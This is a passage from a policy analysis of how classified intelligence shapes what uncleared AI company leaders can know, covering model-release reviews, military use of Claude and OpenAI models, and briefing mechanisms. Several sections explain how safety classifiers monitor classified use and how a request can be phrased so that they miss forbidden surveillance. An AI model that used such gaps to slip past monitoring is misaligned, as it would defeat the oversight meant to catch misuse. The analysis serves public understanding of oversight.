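The deadline for the partnerships was October 3, 2026. It is unclear which companies had joined by then or what intelligence they had received. The memorandum also promised a classified annex within 90 days, so uncleared leaders may be unable to read part of the policy that governs their dealings with the agencies.

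A company's other disputes with the government could affect which threat warnings it receives. The memorandum directs national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as aimed at companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing, but they don't have to. An uncleared chief executive who fights the Pentagon over a contract therefore risks losing warnings whose value he may never have been able to judge. His cleared staff might know what the company would lose, but they could tell him only that it was important.

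### The Nvidia affair

There seems to be no public case of a cleared cell at an AI company withholding a warning from its chief executive. One could have happened without becoming public, because the people involved would be breaking the law if they described the warning. In the nearest public case, which concerns Nvidia, it was apparently the government that kept quiet.

In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed. According to reports cited by Ma, US officials believe that China's Ministry of State Security recruited her, and surveillance showed her passing information to Beijing. China denies any espionage. Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026) reports that people with knowledge of US intelligence told the New York Times that President Trump had received at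 least two warnings about her. Trump says nobody warned him.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told senators on December 3 that officials had never warned him that a woman with whom he had an affair might have ties to Chinese intelligence (DiMolfetta and Croxton, *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns*, 2026). Nvidia's directors opened an investigation after the press reported that he had been the "target of a foreign intelligence effort" (AP, *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy*, 2026). The timing suggests that the directors learned of the suspicion from the news, though they may have known something earlier. The board did not think the affair had exposed company or national secrets.

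Officials may have had a good reason not to warn him. If he had confronted her, she would have learned that the government was watching her. The Conversation's *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders Why the FBI and CIA Didn’t Stop Jensen* (2026) nevertheless raised the question of why the agencies did not step in. Because they waited, a man who ran one of the world's most important AI companies and often met the president could not protect himself or the company from a danger he did not know about.

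According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Vice President JD Vance later offered to have administration officials reassure the board about the return of Jensen Huang, who briefly stopped being chief executive during the scandal. Officials can give such an assurance without revealing any evidence. Directors who accepted it would be relying on the government's judgment of their own chief executive, and could not easily tell whether the assurance rested on intelligence or on the administration's wish to have him back.

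A warning about the chief executive is harder to handle than one about a supplier. If an agency had briefed a cleared security officer at Nvidia, she would have known something about her boss's private life that she couldn't tell him or the board. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, recommends giving others at a company a way to intervene when the boss won't listen. A board could do this by letting the security chief speak to an independent director without the chief executive's permission, but she would still need the agency's permission to repeat what it had told her.

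Companies can also catch spies without classified help. In October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room, and the Justice Department alleged that he had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) said AI companies needed tighter controls on what employees can access. The case also supports the government's caution about telling executives, because anyone listening in would have heard any classified warning a security chief shared in that room.

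### How a model becomes "covered"

Three days before the memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gives the government a role in deciding when to release a model. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process that tests how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.

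Suppose an AI company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and hopes to release it in two months. The scheme is voluntary, so the chief executive first has to decide whether to involve the government. He knows how the model did on the company's own tests but doesn't know the government's threshold, so he cannot be sure whether the model would be covered.

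If he goes ahead, the company gives the government access to the model under agreed protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Officials run the classified tests, and the NSA director decides. The order sets no deadline for that decision and gives the company no right it could enforce in court, so the company has no obvious way to appeal.

If the model is covered, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days before the company releases it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose these partners together. Then the company decides whether to release the model more widely. The order expressly does not authorize a licensing system, so the government cannot use the order to forbid the release.

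### Who may know the threshold, the score and the reasons

The chief executive has to learn at least whether the model is covered, or the company could not follow the scheme. From this he could estimate the threshold. If the company's previous model was not covered and the new one is, the threshold probably lies between their scores on the company's own tests, unless the government has moved it. More submissions could narrow the range. A cleared colleague who knew the threshold could hear his estimate but could not tell him whether it was right.

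The government can make such guessing harder by testing fewer versions. Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models that are close to launch instead of early versions. But then a company doesn't learn that its model is covered until it has spent most of the money and announced its plans to customers or investors.

The order requires officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not specify who decides what is appropriate or who at a company should receive them. If an assessment is classified, an official could reasonably find that the chief executive needs it to help the government prevent cyberattacks, but the chief executive would also need a clearance to receive it.

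The reasons for the score are probably the most sensitive part. The benchmark might test whether a model can break into a copy of a system that a foreign government uses, or find a flaw that the NSA knows about but the manufacturer does not. An engineer who saw the test would learn what the NSA can attack. Yet the engineers who can make the model safer need to know what it did. If they hear only that it crossed the threshold, they may train it to refuse so many requests that it becomes useless to people who defend networks, or they may leave the dangerous ability in place.

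Executive Order 14409 might help with some of this through a separate clearinghouse, where agencies and companies coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Once a manufacturer has fixed a flaw, the government has less reason to keep it secret and could tell the engineers which attack had worried the testers, though often too late for the release.

The 30-day review window is also too short to clear anyone, since a Top Secret clearance takes about eight times that long. Unless the right people already hold clearances when the company submits its model, they will not hear the reasons before the planned release date.

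Suppose the NSA finds that the model is dangerous and asks the company to wait another two months. At the company, only the security chief has seen the assessment, and she agrees with the NSA. The chief executive knows that a rival will release a similar model next week. He can trust her and wait, or release the model and accept a risk he doesn't understand. If a disaster follows, officials can say they warned the company, but he can reply that nobody showed him the evidence. Secrecy also weakens the government's position, because under the order it has to persuade him and it can't use its best arguments.

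An uncleared chief executive might also doubt the NSA's motives. The agency decides which models are covered and, according to the Financial Times, uses one of Anthropic's models for offensive operations. It could want to delay a release to protect American networks, or to exploit foreign ones before their owners can use the new model to find and fix their flaws. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has delayed a release for the second reason, but the chief executive would find it hard to rule out.

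At least part of a government assessment of an AI model can be unclassified. Earlier agreements let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, examine major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release, and the testers published some results in 2024, including results on hacking. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every leading company.

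### The unpublished August framework

On August 4, 2026, officials presented the voluntary scheme to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

An unpublished document is not necessarily classified. A chief executive may be able to read the framework and discuss it with his engineers even if he can't see the benchmark, subject to any confidentiality terms the company accepted. Vagueness was the more immediate problem for the companies at the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models that are "state-of-the-art" and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition. Cleared staff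 might later learn how officials apply the terms, leaving their uncleared colleagues to follow rules without knowing what they mean in practice.

The review will reportedly involve officials from several parts of the administration. Their involvement could add people who understand banking or power grids as well as hacking. It could also make it harder for the security chief to get an answer for the chief executive, because each agency could restrict the information it contributed and the security chief might need permission from all of them.

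Axios reported that submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that employees "would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took this to mean that the company's own staff might lose some access to their model during the review. If so, the engineers would be less able to run their own tests when they most needed an unclassified explanation of what had alarmed the government. The restriction may be narrower, for example covering only the copy that officials examine.

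Smaller labs and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, fear that the framework will favor the largest companies. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which would spare their developers a review. Some observers thought this would help companies trying to catch up, but others worried that customers would prefer closed models that looked government-approved. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

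Secrecy would further disadvantage small labs. They are less likely to employ anyone with a clearance or to have a sponsor for a facility clearance, so even if officials wanted to share a classified assessment, nobody at the company might be able to receive it. A large competitor with a cleared team could eventually learn which capabilities worry the government and design its next model accordingly.

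Critics outside the industry objected too. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that favors stronger rules on AI, said a rulebook doesn't work if only tech companies can read it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to give the work to a civilian agency, wanted it done where the public could see and question it. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers also attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

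The order does not explain why the benchmark is classified, but there is a good case for hiding the test questions. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on questions they had seen, which would make the results meaningless. The questions could also reveal flaws that the NSA knows about. Whether to hide the exact threshold is less clear, since a company that knew it might keep a model just below it, but might also plan its safety work better. Hiding the definition of "state-of-the-art" or the length of the review is much harder to justify, because foreign spies would learn very little from either, and an uncleared board could use them to check whether the company was following the rules.

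### Staff who cannot be cleared

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to require Anthropic to get a license before providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any power to license AI models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. It also cut off its own foreign employees' access. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the decision, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

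The episode shows that a company can contest an order more easily when its leaders can read it. Anthropic's executives knew what the department had demanded and could choose who would argue with the department and explain the suspension to employees and customers themselves. If the government had instead given two cleared employees a classified reason and asked them to get the models withdrawn, the executives would have had little to argue against.

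Export law and clearance rules exclude different people. Export rules do not count US permanent residents as foreign persons, so a researcher with a green card could have kept using the models in June. But she could not get a clearance, which requires citizenship. She might have trained and tested the model and written its safety rules, yet be barred from learning why the NSA thought it dangerous.

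Many researchers could be in that position. Just Security cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, roughly 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Some of them are U.S. citizens, so the share who are ineligible for a clearance is smaller. But a company that reserved all work on covered models for cleared staff would still lose many of the people best able to fix those models.

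A narrower restriction would do less harm. Companies that handle export-controlled technology already use technology control plans, which set out who may see what, and under what conditions. An AI company could let most foreign researchers work on a model while keeping some of them out of tests designed to elicit weapons information. Those tests can expose the people who run them to controlled information even if nothing about the model is classified. The rules on military technology provide for refusing licenses for Chinese nationals, so a company may have to exclude them from some of this work.

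### Proposals for cleared teams

Several proposals would bring AI companies closer to the intelligence agencies, but they deal mainly with who can access the models. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes five levels of security and concludes that a company would need help from the national security community to reach the highest, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that staff on the most advanced projects should hold clearances and work in secure government-style facilities. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, argued in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that the labs were badly exposed to Chinese espionage, partly through their own staff.

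None of the three seems to work out what a cleared team should do when it learns something that the chief executive is not allowed to hear. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, an executive who could not get a clearance would presumably lose control of the most important research, which might resolve the problem, though harshly. RAND's measures would leave the chief executive in charge, but he might have to pay for very expensive protections against threats that only his security staff could be briefed on.

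California law gives job applicants rights to see certain background reports that an employer buys from an outside investigator. One witness told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because an applicant should not see a counterintelligence assessment of himself. Just Security proposes using the memorandum's offer of help with vetting to address this. The government would keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about what access to give the applicant.

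Under that arrangement, nobody at the company would need a clearance. The security chief and the chief executive would know equally little, so she would have no secret to keep from him. He could act quickly on a clear recommendation, and the intelligence source would stay safe. In the case of a new hire who could do another job just as well, this seems a reasonable trade-off.

It would work less well for a senior researcher who leads the company's best team. If the government recommends keeping her away from the weights, the chief executive can measure what the company would lose by complying, but not the danger of leaving her access in place. The government may know that she is passing secrets to a foreign state, or only that her brother works for one. He would probably treat these cases very differently, but the recommendation could read the same in both. He would need to know at least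 whether the concern was about her own conduct, and how confident the agency was.

The researcher would have little chance to defend herself. She never applied for a clearance, so she could not claim the hearing that contractors' employees get, and the government could say that the decision was her employer's. She might sue the company for discrimination. Federal civil rights law protects employers who reject people for failing a national security requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job, but a voluntary recommendation may not count as one. The company might therefore have to justify its decision in court with evidence it had never seen.

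## AI models on classified networks: what vendors' own leaders can see

When the military runs a company's AI model on a classified network, what it does with the model is secret. The company may have promised the public that nobody will use the model for certain purposes. Its chief executive can't keep that promise unless he can find out how the model is being used, and the employees best placed to find out may not be allowed to tell him.

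Anthropic faced this problem first. It dates its support for the US military to June 2024, and until early 2026 its model Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Mathews (2026) reported that the Pentagon got Claude mainly through Palantir, a data analytics company. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted that it not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

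### The question to Palantir

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (Axios, 2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the operation, not just in preparation for it. Axios could not confirm what Claude did. The military had previously used it to analyze satellite images and intelligence.

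Accounts differ on what Anthropic said to Palantir after the Maduro raid. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior administration official who said an Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had involved Claude, in a way that implied disapproval because "people were shot." SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* summarizes a milder account from The Wall Street Journal, in which an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used the model. Anthropic said it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, and had not discussed them with Palantir or other partners outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters."

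These accounts may differ less than they seem to. If an engineer asked how a model had performed just after dozens of people had died, a Palantir executive could easily mistake a technical question for a moral one. Nobody has published the exchange, so outsiders can't tell which kind of question it was.

The Pentagon took the reported concern seriously. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, recalled wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the matter with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who denied that the company had voiced any concern. According to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), Hegseth told Amodei that no company could object to individual uses.

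A vendor that can't see how a customer uses its product can do little besides ask a partner. After this episode, other vendors have reason to hesitate to ask.

When the contract talks failed, the administration declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it from government work. A federal judge in California ruled against those measures in August, calling the government's record "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A narrower case was still pending in Washington. By September, about 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic anyway, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

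### What Anthropic could check

In February, an unnamed source said that Anthropic "has visibility into classified and unclassified usage" and was confident that all of it followed the company's policy, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid* (2026). But in April, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could not manipulate Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to AP's *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon’s claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company said it had no visibility into the model there and no "kill switch".

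Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's government business, declared in a court filing that the company can't see what government users type, according to poweredbyai.app. The filing deserves more weight than an anonymous remark. At a hearing in the California case, the government's lawyer did not dispute that Anthropic can't alter a deployed model, S&P Global reported, though that concerns the company's control over the model, not what it can see.

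Each statement suited Anthropic when it came out. In February the company wanted to show that the military was following its rules, and in April that it could not interfere. The statements could be partly compatible if Palantir was telling Anthropic in general terms how customers used Claude. Anthropic did say that it worked closely with partners to ensure compliance. In that case, Anthropic's confidence depended on what Palantir told it.

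A clearance for Amodei would not have solved this. The government had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, according to a litigation update from Chambers, so at least one senior person there should hold a clearance at that level. But that person must stay informed about the company's own classified operations, which don't include a customer's raid. An official could reasonably decide that nobody at Anthropic needed to know about the raid.

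In June, a Bloomberg interviewer asked Amodei about the first day of the war with Iran, February 28, when a missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System, which ranks targets and helps match weapons to them. Amodei said "we don't know exactly how these models were used," but he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision.

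The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that he could not know the second without knowing the first. That is a little too strict, because he might know that Maven requires a person to approve every strike. But he could not tell from such a rule whether that person had time to think. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. It is unknown whether Claude contributed to the strike on the school.

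SpaceX can launch a satellite without knowing its purpose, but Anthropic's limits are about purpose, so it can't check them from technical details alone.

### OpenAI's promise to verify

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted the next day, rules out using the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

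OpenAI said it would run its models only in the cloud, where it controls the safety filters, and would not install them on devices such as drones. Cleared engineers would help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". OpenAI claimed that this setup would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines. Anthropic made no similar claim in its court filings.

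The contract language OpenAI published prohibits less than the company's red lines do. It allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes, and bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. An engineer who saw the model helping to direct a weapon would therefore have to know which rules applied before she could tell whether anyone had broken the contract.

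On March 2, OpenAI announced an added clause against intentional domestic surveillance. It also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe the contract contained the provision on intelligence agencies. Carson is not neutral, since he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic. An anonymous former Pentagon official thought the word "intentional" gave the government an easy excuse. The word also makes the limit harder to check, because a user's intent is not always clear from a log of requests.

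### What the contract records add

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained by suing the government. They cover agreements worth up to $200 million each that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, as well as later amendments.

All four companies could receive briefings on the Pentagon's "operational missions and threats" to help them develop their technology. In return, they would brief officials on how their models performed and what risks future models might pose.

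Under the OpenAI amendment of February 27, the company's engineers may deploy to combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. The government completely redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which might explain who reviews the model's use and what they may tell the company. OpenAI's executives can presumably read the section, since their company signed the amendment, but employees and investors can't read it to find out how the promise to verify works.

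None of the documents The Intercept received about Google or xAI has an oversight section. This is weak evidence that those companies have no oversight, because the outlet was still waiting for the contracts that cover their work on classified networks.

Another document describes special models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the document a draft and said it had rejected the wording. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then told the outlet to disregard the confirmation, and later said it was not the final version. The Pentagon denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its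 text.

OpenAI's denial is specific, but some records cast doubt on it. On February 6, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document indicating that OpenAI accepted a contract update with the same version number as the one that contains the phrase. None of the released documents is marked as a draft. OpenAI could still be right if the Pentagon released an early draft of that update and the two sides removed the phrase before signing. The wording matters because a refusal is one of the few visible signs that a user has asked for something outside the limits. If the model refuses less often, cleared staff have fewer signs to investigate.

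### What a cleared engineer may report

Suppose an OpenAI engineer at a combatant command sees an analyst use the model to track the movements of people who appear to be Americans. OpenAI's post does not explain what she may then tell the company, but the general rules on classified information suggest an answer.

She could probably discuss it with a cleared safety researcher on the same contract, unless the agency has restricted who may hear about it or the operation belongs to a compartmented program. The people who know about it can therefore often talk to one another, but they run into difficulty when they want to involve someone with the power to act on what they know.

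A cleared employee cannot describe a classified operation to an uncleared executive. She may not even be able to say that the Pentagon has crossed one of OpenAI's red lines. OpenAI has published only three, so the warning alone could reveal that the military is using AI to watch Americans. A longer list would make the same warning less revealing, but a short list is easier for the public to understand.

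She could report the analyst to an inspector general or to the officials who oversee the contract, with some legal protection against reprisals. The government would then learn that someone may have broken the limit, but OpenAI's leaders would not.

The engineers Anthropic has placed inside the NSA could face the same choice. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes them as cleared specialists who evaluate commercial models and make them more secure, but the Financial Times reported that they support offensive operations. An uncleared manager at Anthropic may not be able to find out which description is more accurate.

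### How else the company could learn

OpenAI's filters may be more useful than its engineers. A classifier, a program that sorts requests by type, can block a forbidden request automatically, without anyone at headquarters having to know who made it or why. This is an advantage over a written limit that no software enforces.

A classifier receives only the request and the data sent with it. An analyst might ask the model to find patterns in a set of phone locations without mentioning whose phones they are. The request could look the same whether the phones belonged to foreign soldiers or American protesters. The model could also recommend a target to a person who approves everything it suggests, and the classifier would record that a human had made the decision.

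The classifier's alerts would be classified if they revealed what users had asked. A monthly count of alerts might be unclassified if the Pentagon agreed to release it. But an executive who learned of 12 blocked requests would not know whether an analyst had been testing the filter or trying to break the rules. A count of zero could mean that everyone had followed the rules or that the classifier had missed violations.

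The company might also learn from journalists, as the public did after the Venezuela raid. This is unreliable and usually late.

OpenAI says it could terminate its Pentagon contract if the government violated it. To do so, an uncleared executive would have to trust a cleared employee who could not tell her why termination was justified. If the Pentagon disputed the termination, OpenAI might need classified evidence to defend it, and a court might refuse to hear the case to avoid exposing secrets. The threat to terminate is therefore weaker than in an ordinary contract, though the Pentagon would still dislike losing a model it depends on.

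### The nuclear tests

Anthropic has had more success getting usable information from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons. In April 2024 the two organizations began testing whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The NNSA's experts worked with a version of Claude in a Top Secret environment, so they could ask questions that would themselves have revealed secrets if asked elsewhere.

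Anthropic has not published the experts' findings, so the public can't tell how much information Claude had or which of its answers worried the experts. Anthropic's uncleared engineers could not simply read the transcripts and fix the problems.

The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators, topics and technical details that help distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones about nuclear power or medicine. The list was controlled but not classified, so ordinary technical staff could use it. They used the list to build a classifier and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts, so Anthropic did not have to show the government its users' conversations. In August 2025, the company reported that the classifier had caught about 95% of the harmful prompts in preliminary tests, with no false alarms. The classifier was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

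An uncleared chief executive could pay for the classifier and check how well it worked without learning how to build a bomb. But he would not know why an item was on the list or how close an earlier model had come to being dangerous, so he would struggle to judge whether the classifier was enough.

The arrangement worked partly because Anthropic and the NNSA wanted the same thing, so the NNSA had a reason to write a list that uncleared people could read. The Pentagon has much less reason to produce an unclassified account of how it uses Claude, because Anthropic might use that account to object.

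### Whose job it is to know

The government holds that a vendor doesn't need to know how the military uses its tools, because commanders are responsible for that use. Section 2(d) of the June memorandum on national security AI makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties and preventing unlawful surveillance. Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

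There is a good case for limiting what vendors can see and decide. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a commander knows things about an operation that a vendor doesn't. A company that could read every request on a classified network would also hold a list of targets that foreign spies would want to steal. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a critic of military AI, told The Intercept that it was worrying to let private companies make decisions in war that are "ultimately state obligations".

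Government lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not be sure what was in them, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Since the vendor also can't see how its model is used, both sides have to rely on trust, which the Venezuela dispute had damaged.

Section 2(c) limits what a company can do to a deployed model, but it does not forbid the company from knowing how the model is used. A vendor could receive a classified account of serious failures without being able to switch anything off. Anthropic's setup, as the company described it in court, already satisfied most of this section before the president signed it. OpenAI's setup might not, because the company claimed full control over its safety filters, including the right to update them, and a filter that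 blocks a request arguably prevents the use of the system. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since had to give up some of that control or get approval for its updates.

Vendors can fairly argue that they know their models' weaknesses better than a commander does. If a model starts to misidentify buildings in satellite images, its developers may be the only people who can work out why, and they need examples to do it. Vendors have also made promises that employees and customers rely on. These are stronger reasons for vendors to learn about failures and broad types of use than about particular raids.

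The chain of command also does not cover everything a vendor has promised. Commanders are accountable for obeying the law and government policy. If a company's limit is stricter than either, no commander has a duty under section 2(d) to enforce it, although a contract may bind the Pentagon to it. Small Wars Journal found the memorandum's language on accountability strong but its means of enforcement weak, so even the legal limits may depend on officials being willing to report their colleagues.

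In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, two former officials broadly support keeping responsibility with commanders. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon, warns that this works only if the people in charge respect institutional checks. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to set the limits instead of leaving them to the companies or the president. Inspectors general and congressional committees could then check classified uses against that law without having to tell a vendor's chief executive what they found. The executive could stop promising to police a network he can't see, but he would have to accept whatever limits Congress chose.

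## Ways to tell an uncleared chief executive enough to act

A chief executive deciding whether to keep a doubtful supplier needs to know whether the danger justifies the cost of avoiding it, which he can be told without learning the whole secret. If cutting off the supplier would cost $4 million and a compromise would cost $40 million, for example, cutting it off pays when the chance of a compromise is above 10%, because the expected loss from keeping the supplier is then more than $4 million.

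### What unexplained advice is worth

The security chief can usually recommend cutting off the supplier without giving a reason. Before hearing her advice, the chief executive in the example puts the chance of a compromise at 5%. He keeps the supplier because his expected loss from doing so is $2 million, while dropping it would cost $4 million. Her advice should change his mind only if her cleared cell flags compromised suppliers much more often than sound ones.

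Suppose the cell advises cutting off 80% of compromised suppliers and also 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 suppliers like this one, 50 would be compromised, and the cell would flag 40 of them. It would also flag 95 of the 950 sound ones. About 30% of the flagged suppliers would therefore be compromised, and the expected loss from keeping one rises to about $12 million. He should take the advice. But the same advice from a cell that flags 40% of sound suppliers is worth much less:

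| Invented example, per 1,000 suppliers | 10% false alarms | 40% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised suppliers flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Sound suppliers flagged | 95 | 380 |
| Chance that a flagged supplier is compromised | about 30% | about 9.5% |
| Expected loss from keeping it | about $12 million | about $3.8 million |
| Cost of cutting it off | $4 million | $4 million |

The advice is not worth following if the cell flags more than about 38% of sound suppliers. If the chief executive's starting estimate had been 1%, even the better cell's advice would have raised it to only about 7.5%, and he should have kept the supplier.

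A chief executive can judge unexplained advice only by the security team's known record. A new team has no record, so an executive who follows its first warning is relying on its members' reputations. Hearing more than the recommendation helps the executive most at that stage.

### Tear lines

A tear line can give an uncleared chief executive some of the facts. ODNI's Intelligence Community Directive 209, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, generally requires intelligence agencies to issue threat reports with tear lines. The facts and judgments in a tear line must be consistent with the original report, so an agency can't soften a warning so much that its meaning changes.

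A tear line may still be classified. The directive requires a lower classification only "when possible", so a Top Secret report could come with a Secret tear line that the chief executive can't read either. But unevaluated reports that identify a specific American person, target, place or method of attack must have unclassified tear lines, which could help if the report names the company's data center.

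If a report has no usable tear line, another intelligence agency can request one. Companies have no such right, so the security chief would have to persuade the agency that briefed her to request one, or to write one if the report is its own. The agency that wrote the report generally has seven days to answer a routine request, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to critical infrastructure. It must justify a refusal, and the requesting agency can appeal. The requesting agency can also propose wording, which might help the security chief get approval for a single sentence, such as a warning not to let a particular supplier service the machines that hold model weights.

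The directive's exceptions are a bigger problem. Agencies may leave out counterintelligence information, which could easily cover a report that foreign spies have taken over a supplier. They may also leave out sensitive compartmented information, which often includes intercepted messages.

Tear lines also give little information about how likely the danger is. For unevaluated domestic threat reports, the directive provides two labels for a source's credibility, "undetermined" and "potentially credible". The second means that the agency has some basis for believing the source. In the example, the chief executive needs to know whether the chance of a compromise is above 10%, but with a potentially credible source it could be 8% or 90%. Agencies must add whatever context they can without exposing the source, and must tell recipients if they change their assessment of it. The chief executive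 should ask for that context and for any such updates.

The government has often separated useful details from their secret origins. When the Department of Homeland Security's cyber center found that companies needed classified information about an attack, it worked with the agency that owned the information to produce an unclassified bulletin, according to ODNI, DHS, DOD and DOJ's *Sharing of Cyber Threat Indicators and Defensive Measures by the Federal Government* (2016). During a wave of attacks on US banks in 2012 and 2013, American officials sent 129 other countries a total of 130,000 internet addresses that the attackers had used. The countries could clean infected computers without knowing who was behind the attacks, and a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2013) says the addresses helped some of them do so.

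### One-day clearances for bank staff

An agency can read the chief executive in for a single briefing. The FBI gives temporary clearances to victims and likely victims of cyberattacks so they can see specific classified information that might help stop an attack. This avoids the wait for an ordinary Top Secret clearance, which takes most of a year.

The emergency exception to the clearance rules could in principle cover a founder who isn't a US citizen, but it would rarely apply to a supplier. Officials who use it must disclose the absolute minimum and limit the number of recipients, according to the text on FindLaw.

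The bank attacks led to the largest known use of one-day clearances. The attackers flooded banks' websites with traffic to knock them offline, and typically hit a handful of the country's top banks each week, according to Dark Reading's *FBI Briefs Bank Executives On DDoS Attack Campaign* (2013). US intelligence officials blamed Iran. In April 2013, the FBI cleared scores of bank executives and security officers for a day and brought them to more than 40 of its field offices for a classified video conference. Richard McFeely, a senior FBI official, said it covered "who was behind the keyboards". He told a Senate committee that executives from 40 banks had received briefings, according to American Banker's *FBI Gave 40 Bankers Classified Cyberattack Briefings*.

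What the banks did with this information is not public, and McFeely would not discuss what they had heard. They had already spent millions of dollars restoring their websites and keeping them online. SiliconANGLE's *FBI Enlists US Bank's Help To Head Off Iranian Cyber Attacks* (2013) reports that McFeely urged the banks to share their own data on the attacks, so the FBI may have wanted to learn from them too. The briefing may not have given them much to act on, because a bank can block a flood of traffic without knowing who sent it. However, its board might approve a larger budget if it knew that a government was responsible.

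Some of those who attended were security officers rather than chief executives. Their clearances lasted a day, but their duty to keep the secret presumably lasted longer. When they returned to their banks, their bosses might well have asked what the FBI had told them, and they could not have answered.

### Briefings for technology chief executives

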